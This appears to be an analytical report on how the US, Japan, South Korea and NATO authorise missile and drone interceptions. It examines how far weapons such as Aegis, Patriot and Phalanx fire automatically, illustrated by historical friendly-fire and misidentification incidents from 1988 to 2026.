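North Korea's 2017 plan was to land missiles 30 km from Guam. Early in its flight, such a missile looks almost the same as one meant to hit the island. If the launch was only a demonstration, it may not have been an armed attack, so a Japanese captain who fired would have been guessing at North Korea's intentions.

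Japan might also need a request from Washington before intercepting a missile in defence of the United States. According to *Strengthening the U.S.-Japan Alliance* (2020), the two governments disagree on whether a state must declare that it is under attack and ask for help before another state may use force on its behalf. Japan follows the International Court of Justice, which ruled in a case brought by Nicaragua that the assisting state cannot rely on its own assessment that an attack has occurred. The United States strongly disputes this. On Japan's view, at least two governments must communicate before such an interception, though Washington could make the request earlier in the crisis.

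The US-Japan treaty does not oblige Japan to shoot down missiles aimed at Guam, because its mutual defence clause covers only attacks on territory under Japanese administration. Onodera was claiming a right to defend Guam, and a government could decline to use that right.

Critics doubt that the conditions would restrain a government that wanted to use the survival-threatening basis. Christopher Hughes, the Japan specialist at Warwick University, calls Japan's domestic constraints "hollow" in *Japan's Strategic Trajectory and Collective Self-Defence* and thinks this makes Japan more likely to use force to assist the United States. Onodera's argument supports Hughes's view because it could cover many attacks. Almost any serious blow to American forces in the Pacific would weaken the deterrent that protects Japan. The Japan Innovation Party rejected the survival-threatening basis altogether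 in 2015 and wanted a specialist committee to examine whether the conditions for a defence operation had been met.

The government can reply that its ministers must still persuade the Cabinet and answer to the Diet. These checks are a real safeguard against a long campaign but a weaker one against a single interception, which would be over before the Diet met.

The breadth of the concept matters beyond missile defence. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could create a survival-threatening situation, and relations with China deteriorated sharply. To avoid such a reaction, a government may prefer not to say in advance which attacks would qualify.

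The 2015 framework still applied in late 2026. That November, the Japanese government was preparing a new National Defense Strategy. *Japan eyes stronger denial capabilities with U.S. under defense policy*, in Japan Today, reported that the strategy might commit Japan to stronger capabilities, coordinated with the United States, "to deny" an adversary's aggression. A strategy document can change what Japan buys and practises, but not the conditions in the statute. The Japanese and U.S. militaries already rehearse joint responses to air and missile attacks, as in an exercise the Japan Joint Staff Office announced in February 2026, but in a real attack each would still need its own government's permission.

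### Two chains of command in South Korea

South Korea's air force operates its Patriot and Cheongung-II batteries. In peacetime it takes orders from South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff, who answer to the defence minister and the president. A US Army brigade operates the American Patriots in the country and the THAAD battery at Seongju, in the south-east. The brigade answers to the commander of US Forces Korea, and South Korean officers cannot order the THAAD battery to fire.

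The United States can also move its batteries elsewhere, as it did in 2025 when it sent Patriots from South Korea to the Middle East for several months. Seoul therefore has a practical reason to own enough interceptors to defend the country without them.

Two forces defending the same small area have to avoid wasting interceptors on one missile while another gets through. Each force has an operations centre that tracks missiles and assigns targets. A data link between the centres lets officers compare tracks and divide the work, while each force keeps control of its own weapons.

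In a war, the two chains of command would come together under the Combined Forces Command, which has an American commander and a South Korean deputy. With both governments' agreement, it would take operational control of designated South Korean forces. An American air force general leads its air component and would direct the combined air defence. This is the region's closest counterpart to SACEUR's role, but SACEUR's air defence system also operates in peacetime. President Lee Jae-myung's government, which took office in June 2025, wants wartime command of the combined forces to pass to a South Korean general before Lee's term ends in 2030.

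South Korea's rules for firing at missiles are secret. An attack on Seoul might leave a minute or less to decide whether to fire, so the government has almost certainly delegated that decision to officers. Otherwise, many missiles would land before anyone gave an order.

A slower incident in December 2022 offers some public evidence about the rules for drones. Five North Korean drones crossed the border, and one reached northern Seoul. South Korean forces fired about 100 rounds and hit none of them. The American-led United Nations Command, which oversees the 1953 armistice, investigated and concluded a month later that the attempts to shoot them down were consistent with its armistice rules of engagement. It applied those rules even though South Korean forces had fired their own weapons under their own commanders.

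Seoul calls its system Korea Air and Missile Defense and has kept it formally separate from a regional American system. One reason is the assurances that eased the dispute with China in 2017. Another is geography, since interceptors that work only above the atmosphere cannot stop the low-flying missiles that threaten South Korea. Sharing a system with Japan would also be controversial in South Korea, which Japan once ruled, especially if South Korean radars or interceptors seemed to protect Japanese territory.

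Critics in South Korea have long suspected that this separation exists mostly in name. They can point to the data link with American forces and to Seoul's April 2024 decision to buy SM-3 interceptors for its newest destroyers. These interceptors could be useful against North Korean missiles on high trajectories but could also help defend Japan or American bases.

The purchase makes closer technical cooperation possible, but a government can buy the same interceptor as its ally and still keep the right to decide when to fire it, as Japan has done for years. Seoul has not put its batteries under a regional commander or agreed in advance to defend Japan. Either step would make the suspicion much more plausible.

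### The arrangements compared

The contrast with NATO is clearest if the two American alliances are kept apart from the three-way arrangement:

| | NATO | US-Japan | US-South Korea | All three countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on North Korean missiles |
| Common command | Yes, in peacetime too | No | In wartime, for designated forces | No |
| Advance authority to fire | Common rules, with national caveats | Separate national rules | Separate national rules in peacetime | None |
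| Duty to consult | Yes, if a member feels threatened | Yes, if Japan's security or peace in the Far East is threatened | Yes, if either feels threatened by an armed attack | Political pledge only |

Japan's advance orders show that a state can pre-delegate authority without an allied command, and South Korea has probably done the same. Their reason is the short flight time of North Korean missiles, which does not depend on whether either country has an ally.

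The duties to consult concern threats and attacks in general, and none requires a government to consult an ally before each interception. If a North Korean missile were heading for Japan, South Korea could supply the warning within seconds and leave the interception to Japan. No treaty obliges South Korea to intercept the missile itself, so doing so would be a new political choice.

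## How much of the decision machines make

A Japanese crew acting under an advance order may fire without asking a politician first, but the order does not specify how much of the work the crew does and how much the ship's computers do. Four examples show different combinations of authority and automation.

| | People do most of the work | Machines do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Authority granted before the incident | A pilot firing under standing rules, as a French pilot probably did over Latvia in June 2026 | A warship's Phalanx gun in automatic mode |
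| Political approval during the incident | An American fighter shooting down an object over Canada in 2023 | An American cruiser shooting down a satellite in 2008 |

Two allied leaders can decide on a single shot if the target is slow enough. On 11 February 2023 an American F-22 destroyed an unidentified object drifting over the Yukon, in north-west Canada. NORAD had been tracking the object since the previous evening, so President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had time to discuss it and approve the shot.

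In February 2008 the cruiser USS *Lake Erie* destroyed a failing American spy satellite moving at nearly 8 km a second. No person could have aimed at it, so the ship's computers calculated the interception and did nearly all the technical work. The engagement was not automated, however, because the computers had no authority to fire and the crew waited for an order from the defence secretary, Robert Gates.

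### From approval to veto

A person can have three levels of control over a weapon, and they differ most in what happens if that person does nothing.

| Level of control | If the person does nothing | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot | The weapon does not fire | Fire or refuse |
| Supervision with a veto | The weapon fires | Stop the shot |
| No effective veto | The weapon fires | Nothing that would stop this shot |

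Military writers describe these levels as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A confused or distracted operator prevents the weapon from firing if each shot needs approval, but lets it fire if the operator is only supervising.

An operator's veto is effective only if there is time to use it. In an invented example, a console shows a target 12 seconds before the weapon fires, and the operator needs 3 seconds to notice it and 2 to press the stop button. That leaves 7 seconds to judge whether the target is hostile. If four targets appear together, the operator has less than 2 seconds for each. A larger attack can therefore remove the operator's effective control without any change to the equipment.

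### Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx

The American, Japanese and South Korean navies all use Aegis, which connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Its automatic mode exists mainly because of missiles that skim the sea. A radar 20 metres above the water first detects a missile flying at a height of 5 metres when it is about 28 km away. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second then takes about 90 seconds to reach the ship, and one at 900 metres a second takes about 30.

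Aegis has several modes. In manual mode, the crew chooses the target and launches the missile. In the intermediate modes, the computer ranks the threats and prepares the shot, but a person must order the launch. In the most automatic mode, called Auto-Special, the system launches at any track that matches rules the crew has activated.

The crew writes these rules, called doctrine statements, using conditions that a computer can test, such as a track's speed, height, distance, direction and identity. One statement might cover unidentified objects that approach below 100 metres at more than 250 metres a second. A doctrine statement works like a pre-delegated rule of engagement, except that every condition has to be measurable. A commander can estimate whether wreckage will probably miss a village, but a computer would need a map and a model of how debris falls.

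Even in Auto-Special, the crew can cancel a statement, mark a track as friendly or order the system to hold fire. A key switch also blocks all launches until someone turns it. Public descriptions of these modes mostly cover defending ships against aircraft and cruise missiles. They do not show which mode a crew uses to fire at a ballistic missile heading for an ally.

A Patriot battery's computer classifies each track as an aircraft or a type of missile, largely from its speed, height and path, and ranks the tracks by urgency. In semi-automatic mode, it recommends an engagement and an operator presses the button to launch. In automatic mode, the system launches without that step, which is most useful against ballistic missiles because they leave the crew the least time. The launch then depends heavily on the classification, and classification errors led to deaths in 2003.

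The crew can still intervene after a launch. In American air defence, "cease fire" stops new launches but lets missiles in flight continue, while "hold fire" also tells the crew to destroy those missiles if they can. Officers separately set how freely a battery may shoot. Under "weapons tight" it may engage only targets identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" anything not identified as friendly. A battery can have broad authority with little automation, as when it is at "weapons free" but an operator presses the button for every shot.

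Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship from missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. In automatic mode it searches for targets, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has hit. It assesses targets mainly by whether their speed and course would make them hit the ship. In manual mode it signals that it is ready, and an operator must fire it.

Phalanx has an effective range of roughly 1.5 km, which a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers in five seconds. People therefore control the gun mostly beforehand, by deciding when to switch it to automatic and where it must not fire, though they can also order it to stop. In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx in the Red Sea against a cruise missile that had come within about 1.6 km. Public reports do not specify which mode the gun was in.

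### The people in NATO's accounts of 2026

SHAPE credited NATO personnel with every step of the interception on 4 March 2026, but did not say whether an operator approved the launch or supervised a system that could launch by itself. Based on the earlier time budget, an operator would probably have had a few minutes to approve the launch.

None of the Baltic engagements was automated. According to official accounts, pilots went through an approval procedure before firing over Estonia in May, and held fire over Kaunas in November. Sensors may have done more of the identifying over Lithuania in September, but it was still Italian pilots who fired.

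Officials have not described any of the four ballistic missile interceptions as automated either. This is only weak evidence that they were not, because armed forces rarely reveal which mode a weapon was in.

### The American rules

American interceptors provide much of the air and missile defence in both regions, so American policy on automatic fire matters to allies who had no part in writing it. The main policy document is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes supervised weapons, which operators must be able to stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

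The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a single target or a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class of targets. If an operator marks 20 tracks on a screen and orders the system to engage them, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if the machine sets the timing. It is autonomous if the operator tells it to engage anything approaching above a certain speed.

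The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before armed forces receive them. It exempts supervised weapons for "local defense" against time-critical or saturation attacks, which arrive too fast or in numbers too large for ordinary procedures. To qualify, the weapons must protect crewed vehicles and ships, or installations with people in them, and must select equipment rather than people as targets. Exempt weapons still undergo testing and legal review.

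The directive names no weapons, but Phalanx clearly fits the exemption, as do Aegis and Patriot in automatic mode when they defend their own ship or base. The exemption fits less well when a destroyer protects an ally's town from a ballistic missile, which is hard to call local defence. But it also covers networked weapons away from the installation they protect, so a lawyer might apply it to the interception of a missile heading for a base such as İncirlik. If an operator selected each target, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and would not need this exemption.

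The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. The 2023 revision made the review process clearer without adding major new limits, according to advocates and experts cited by Breaking Defense (2023). In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed that version as the latest. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

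The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change, but the notice need not be public, so a revision may already exist.

Trump's memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning people can monitor them and take corrective action. This is a weaker safeguard than a veto, because the corrective action can come after a system has fired at the wrong target.

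A Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would put stricter requirements into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon would need Congress to change a statute, whereas it can rewrite a directive on its own. Under the draft, weapons would have to allow operators to supervise them, intervene or end an engagement, and take manual control. They would also have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

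Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could harm alliances. If an autonomous weapon caused an incident, he wrote, host countries might restrict American access to their bases and airspace, which would give adversaries a reason to trigger such incidents. This is a serious concern for NATO's missile defence, which relies on American equipment in Poland, Romania, Spain and Türkiye.

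### NATO and Japan

NATO's public rules are much less detailed. The AI principles it adopted in 2021 call for "appropriate human-machine interaction", clear human responsibility and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The American directive uses the same adjective, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2018 the US government said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. The time available to engage is one of the factors, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. So the standard may require less human judgement when there is less time. That makes it workable for a ship under attack, but does little to address the worry that speed will push people out of the decision.

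Japan told the United Nations in 2024 that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its defence ministry's June 2025 guidelines rule out research and development on such weapons and require a review of other high-risk military uses of AI. Japanese warships nevertheless carry Phalanx guns, which can fire automatically. This is consistent with the policy if a crew supervises the gun, and a weapon that destroys only uncrewed missiles might not count as lethal. The published terms of Japan's interception orders specify who may fire, where and at what, but not whether the weapon may fire automatically.

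### AI that recommends and AI that fires

The automatic modes of Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx date from the 1970s and 1980s and follow rules that people wrote. Newer AI learns patterns from data, and the allies plan to use it mainly for the earlier steps in an interception.

NATO's 2025 air and missile defence policy mentions AI only as a possible aid to analysing surveillance data and fusing reports from many sensors into one picture. If two radars track the same drone, fusion should show the commander one drone instead of two. Software that could also distinguish birds from drones might have prevented the false alarm over Lithuania in September 2026. This kind of AI influences what the person who fires a weapon believes, but it does not fire weapons itself.

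In the Ankara declaration, NATO leaders pledged to adopt "powerful AI models" but did not say who or what may fire. In 2025 NATO's military command bought a version of Maven Smart System, an American program that uses AI to analyse intelligence and help find targets. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the American version provides an intelligence picture but does not plan missions or coordinate thousands of drones in real time.

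Networked command systems are more closely involved in the decision to fire. The US Army's IBCS, which Poland has also bought, can pair a launcher with a radar from a different type of battery. Its makers want it to connect any sensor to the best available weapon. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign 10 interceptors to 10 incoming missiles, one each. Software can find a good plan immediately, but an officer with 20 seconds to approve it cannot compare it with many others. The software therefore largely determines which plan the officer considers, although the officer can still reject it.

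CSIS argues that such software should count as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without an operator. The American directive partly supports this, because its test is whether an operator selects the targets. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and an armed force could describe its command software that way. The CSIS proposal would close this gap, and would also cover some software that only recommends, since CSIS wants the directive to apply to any AI agent whose actions can lead to a kill. The directive already has a category for weapons that find and rank targets but leave the selection to an operator.

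Some AI guides a weapon after a person has chosen the target. Merops, an American interceptor drone that Poland and Romania began to deploy in late 2025, can use AI to close in on a drone when jamming disrupts the interceptor's communications. If an operator has already selected the target, the AI is carrying out a person's decision. That limit on the AI's role may depend more on policy than on engineering. Just Security describes an American attack drone that could reportedly complete a mission alone but whose operators must approve each strike.

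Golden Dome, the missile shield for the United States that Trump announced in May 2025, could increase the pressure to automate firing. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that would hit a missile while its engine is still burning. A solid-fuel intercontinental missile burns for about three minutes. If sensors needed 45 seconds to establish its track and the interceptor flew for two minutes, 15 seconds would remain for a decision. That is too little time to call the president, so commanders would need authority in advance, and perhaps an automatic mode. Public descriptions of the plan focus on its sensors and interceptors and reveal little about who would order a shot.

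The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using the large general-purpose models behind recent progress in AI inside autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In that dispute, in early 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such models were not reliable enough.

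### Large attacks and slow drones

The third premise of the argument about speed is that governments which grant authority in advance will let machines make more of the decision. Large attacks provide the best support for it. A crew can approve every shot only if

number of targets × time to approve each ≤ time available

With 60 seconds available and 10 seconds for each approval, the crew can handle six missiles. If 20 arrive, 14 get through unless the crew changes its method. It could let the system fire automatically or approve all 20 tracks as one group. Group approval works if the targets arrive together and the crew is confident that none are friendly, but it works badly if missiles, decoys and aircraft arrive from several directions over several minutes.

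In October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300 attack drones at Ukraine, or about 170 a day, and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, according to CSIS. Ukraine has relied heavily on people to fight the drones, including gunners on trucks and pilots who steer interceptor drones. People can fight so many drones because the drones are slow, but the work takes thousands of trained people. Countries with smaller forces may therefore find automation more attractive.

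The drones over the Baltic states came one at a time, some staying for half an hour or more. Crews needed that time mainly to identify each object and work out where its wreckage would land. An automatic mode would have saved a few seconds at the end and removed the person best able to notice a village below. NATO's 2025 policy describes coordination with civil aviation as essential to air defence. Busy airspace strengthens the case for human approval, because a controller on the telephone may know about a lost private plane that is not recorded in the weapon's computer.

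Automation could still help in such airspace by identifying aircraft. The US government argued in a 2018 paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated identification and engagement can make attacks more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. This is plausible for identification, and forces can get much of the benefit while leaving the decision to fire to a person.

The record does not show pre-delegation leading steadily to automatic fire. The automatic Phalanx gun entered service in 1980, long before the current debate, and in 2026 allied pilots were still firing under rules that governments had approved in advance. Pre-delegation makes automation easier, since a machine can hardly fire in time if a minister has to approve each target. But governments also need a reason to remove the person from the firing decision, and large, fast attacks on a ship or base are a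 much better reason than stray drones.

### A veto that lasts seconds

Critics of supervised weapons argue that an operator with only a few seconds to veto an engagement has control in name only. An operator who sees only the computer's symbols has no independent way to check them, and knows that a wrong veto could kill everyone on the ship. Most operators would therefore let the machine fire. Governments could then claim that a human was in control even though the operator had only watched.

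The directive's definition gives this criticism some force, because a supervised weapon must let operators intervene before damage becomes unacceptable. If nobody can realistically do so, the weapon arguably falls outside the exemption and needs senior approval. The Pentagon could reply that the requirement concerns the total damage and not every shot, so an operator who stops the system after one mistake has prevented worse. That reply suits a gun firing at a series of missiles but is much less convincing when the first shot hits an airliner.

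Defenders of these weapons answer that people exercise control earlier, by choosing the mode, the zone and the class of target. This matches American policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, "human judgment" does not require manual control and concerns decisions about how, when, where and why forces use a weapon. A captain who activates an automatic mode only on the open sea, against fast, low-flying objects, has ruled out most mistakes before anything appears on the radar.

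This is a sound defence when the captain can predict what will enter the zone. Near a coast with airliners, allied jets and stray drones, the same settings could cover objects the captain never considered, and someone would have to use the veto to make up for poorly chosen settings. For a gun that protects one ship at sea, human control can rest mostly on the earlier choice of settings, but approval of each shot is worth keeping wherever there are minutes to decide.

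In an alliance, the person who chooses the settings may also serve a government other than that of the people living under the defended airspace. An American captain could activate an automatic mode that covers part of an ally's airspace, and the ally's minister would have no direct control over it. Governments could reserve a say over modes and zones through the North Atlantic Council's rules or the terms on which they host allied forces. It is not publicly known whether any has done so.

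## When the system fires at the wrong object

Whoever chooses a weapon's settings or approves a rule for firing has to predict what will later appear on the radar, and the prediction can go wrong in several ways. A false warning is a warning of an attack that is not happening. In a wrong identification, the crew or the computer mistakes a real object for something else. Even when the crew identifies the target correctly, debris or a stray interceptor can harm people on the ground.

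War produces many false warnings. GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, an official American account of the 1991 Gulf War, quotes a witness who spent two hours in a hot chemical suit because a radar had confused returning American B-52 bombers with Iraqi Scud missiles. US Space Command generated five false alarms in late December 1990, before the fighting began. Three came from real missiles that Iraq was test-firing, so a sensor can work properly and still set off a false warning.

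On 13 April 2023, Japan issued a false public alert in Hokkaido that a North Korean missile was about to land on or near the island. The government withdrew the prediction about 20 minutes later. It explained that its system had detected an object that appeared to be heading for Hokkaido and had then lost it. The interception order of the following month required confirmation by Japan's own system, which protects against another country's false warning but not against a mistaken prediction by Japan's own computers.

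The cause of harm on the ground is often hard to trace at first. When allied jets shot down drones over Poland in September 2025, something smashed the roof of a house in the village of Wyryki. Early reports blamed a drone, but within about a week the minister who oversees Poland's security services said a missile from a Polish jet was the likely cause. Arms Control Wonk's *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* examines a launch by an American-operated Patriot and damage to a neighbourhood on the island of Sitra. A video shows the interceptor flying low towards the horizon and disappearing behind a building, followed 1.3 seconds later by a bright flash.

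### Two aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait

American Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing three people. The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As it descended, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The crew checked it with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a system in which a friendly aircraft automatically answers a coded radio signal. The Tornado did not answer, and the crew shot it down, killing both airmen.

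US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). CENTCOM attributed the misidentification to a failure in the aircraft's IFF.

The British inquiry agreed about the failure, which was probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. But the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight groups of contributory factors, and five of them concern the Patriot. The Patriot's computer used criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, although the inquiry thought they should have matched the known threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not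 see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but the US Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. By the British account, the crew decided to launch. Their approval added little protection because almost everything they knew about the target came from the system.

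Patriot units then left their computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby as a precaution, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready again. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this failed on 2 April. A missile track appeared, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

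CENTCOM gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and that the centre ordered the launch. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, believes the crews were not tracking the jet. He thinks electromagnetic interference created a false track, and that the interceptor found no missile there and homed in on the F/A-18 with its own seeker. This would explain how trained operators could confuse a jet with a much faster missile, which CENTCOM's summary left open.

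The two accounts also differ on discipline. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at headquarters, but a CENTCOM spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both could be true if a more senior officer rejected the recommendation.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused any damage. Over the same 30 days, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The two shootdowns look very different depending on what one divides them by:

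mistakes per friendly sortie = 2 / 41,000, or about 1 in 20,000

mistakes per engagement = 2 / (9 + 2), or about 18 per cent

The imbalance is greater still over Europe in peacetime, with roughly 30,000 flights a day. A computer that mistook only one flight in a million for a missile would still make about 11 such errors a year, nearly three times the number of missiles that NATO shot down on their way to Türkiye in March 2026.

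After the second shootdown, the US Air Force took engagement authority away from Patriot units, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively removed them from the fight, since there is often too little time to ask permission to engage a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more missiles at the units, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done. The Defense Science Board wanted to fix IFF, improve data sharing and give operators more control over the battery.

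In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces these shootdowns to flaws in how armed forces acquire and develop software.

### When two sensors agree

Better data sharing might well have saved the Tornado. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, and the British inquiry thought a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the jet as friendly. But in the F/A-18 case, sharing data spread the error. The first battery reported a missile, headquarters labelled the track as one, and a second battery then reported a missile. According to CENTCOM's summary, each report made the operators more confident in the other reports.

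A second sensor is a useful check only if it is unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each of two sensors wrongly reports a missile once in 1,000 tracks. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same track once in a million (0.001 × 0.001). If the same interference affects both, they could be wrong together almost once in 1,000, and the second report raises confidence without adding much evidence. Two nearby Patriot radars running the same software are therefore a poor check on each other. An infrared satellite is a better check because a false radar track produces no hot exhaust for it to detect.

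Waiting for confirmation can also prevent crews from engaging real missiles. If two sensors each detect 95 per cent of real missiles independently, both will detect only about 90 per cent. Requiring both detections would about double the share of missiles that crews could not engage, from 5 to about 10 per cent.

A network can also make one sensor look like two. One ship might share a false track, which a second ship merges into its own picture and sends back. Unless the network records where each report came from, the first ship may take its own error for confirmation. On the link between the United States, Japan and South Korea, a false report could reach all three countries within seconds. Japan requires confirmation by its own system, but this helps only if that system is not just repeating the shared data.

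### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew concluded that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter.

The US Navy's inquiry established from the data tapes that the ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But operators told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

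Aegis showed the airliner's correct altitude and transponder code, but people had to work out from them what the aircraft was. The crew seem to have misread or misreported the data under stress, rather than knowingly overruled the computer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) therefore overstates what the system did when it says that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and that the crew rejected its answer.

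The network may have added to the confusion. Two American ships had given the airliner different track numbers, and the system kept only one of them. The discarded number was later reassigned to an American aircraft that was descending far away. According to one later explanation, Rogers asked about the old number and received an answer about the American aircraft. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had judged the airliner harmless but did not intervene in time.

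People who want less automation can cite the Patriot crews, who relied on a computer that was wrong. The *Vincennes* crew made their mistake despite correct data, so people who want more automation can cite that case. But a more automatic Aegis would have spared the airliner only if someone had written a rule that excluded climbing aircraft with a civilian code. Under a rule based on speed, direction and the lack of a confirmed identity, the system could have fired at it as well.

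### Friendly aircraft in plain view

In June 1996 an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a gunnery target past the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* during a Pacific exercise. The ship's Phalanx gun hit the aircraft instead of the target. Both crew members ejected and survived. An investigation found that an officer had given the order to fire before the A-6 was out of the gun's reach. Everybody involved knew that the aircraft was friendly, but the Phalanx does not distinguish friend from foe.

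Kuwait, which hosts American forces, shot down three US F-15E fighters on the morning of 2 March 2026, in the first days of the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirmed that Kuwaiti air defences had fired by mistake during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

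The cause is less certain. CENTCOM's phrase "air defenses" suggests a battery on the ground, but an unnamed American official told the Wall Street Journal that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had launched three missiles. A second official said this happened soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). CENTCOM declined to comment during its investigation.

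The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger by the Day* describes it as highly improbable that a pilot would make the same mistake three times, especially at close range. It cites a similar case from 1994, when two American F-15 pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, including British, French and Turkish officers. The pilots had flown past the helicopters to look at them and mistaken them for Iraqi ones. Requiring pilots to see the target reduces the risk of a mistake but does not remove it.

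Such mistakes continued through 2026. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that an American F-16 went down on 4 December after another American aircraft fired on it. The incident followed Iranian drone and missile attacks near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot survived. The Pentagon announced that it would stop using the term "friendly fire" and call these cases "incorrect targeting".

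### Przewodów, November 2022

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile struck a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village a few kilometres from the Ukrainian border, and killed two men. Within hours the Associated Press, citing one anonymous American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. It later withdrew the report. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and Latvia's defence minister also blamed Russia. Poland's foreign ministry called the missile Russian-made, but either side could have fired it, because both used the Soviet-designed S-300 air defence system.

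Poland raised the readiness of some units and considered asking for consultations under Article 4, but it did not retaliate. President Joe Biden soon said that the missile's trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. A NATO surveillance aircraft over Poland had reportedly tracked the missile.

The North Atlantic Council met the next day. Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said the missile had probably come from Ukrainian air defences, and Poland dropped the idea of invoking Article 4. Experts working for Polish prosecutors reached the same conclusion in 2023. The Ukrainian crew had most likely fired at a real threat, and the interceptor went astray. The officials who blamed Russia had misidentified the missile.

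NATO is not known to have any rule for responding automatically to an impact like this one. A machine could have intercepted the missile without identifying who had launched it, because interception required only the missile's path, a predicted impact point and enough time. Similarly, the allied pilot who shot down a probably Ukrainian drone over Estonia in 2026 did not need to know whose it was.

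To strike back, a machine would have needed far more information: the launch point, the owner of the launcher, the target its crew had meant to hit and whether the missile had malfunctioned. Radar can often supply the launch point within minutes, but it cannot show what the crew intended. Investigators inferred that from the wider situation, in which Ukrainian batteries were firing at Russian missiles near the border. A rule that treated any Soviet-designed missile landing in Poland during a Russian attack as Russian would have seemed sensible but would have blamed the wrong country.

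### Do people trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

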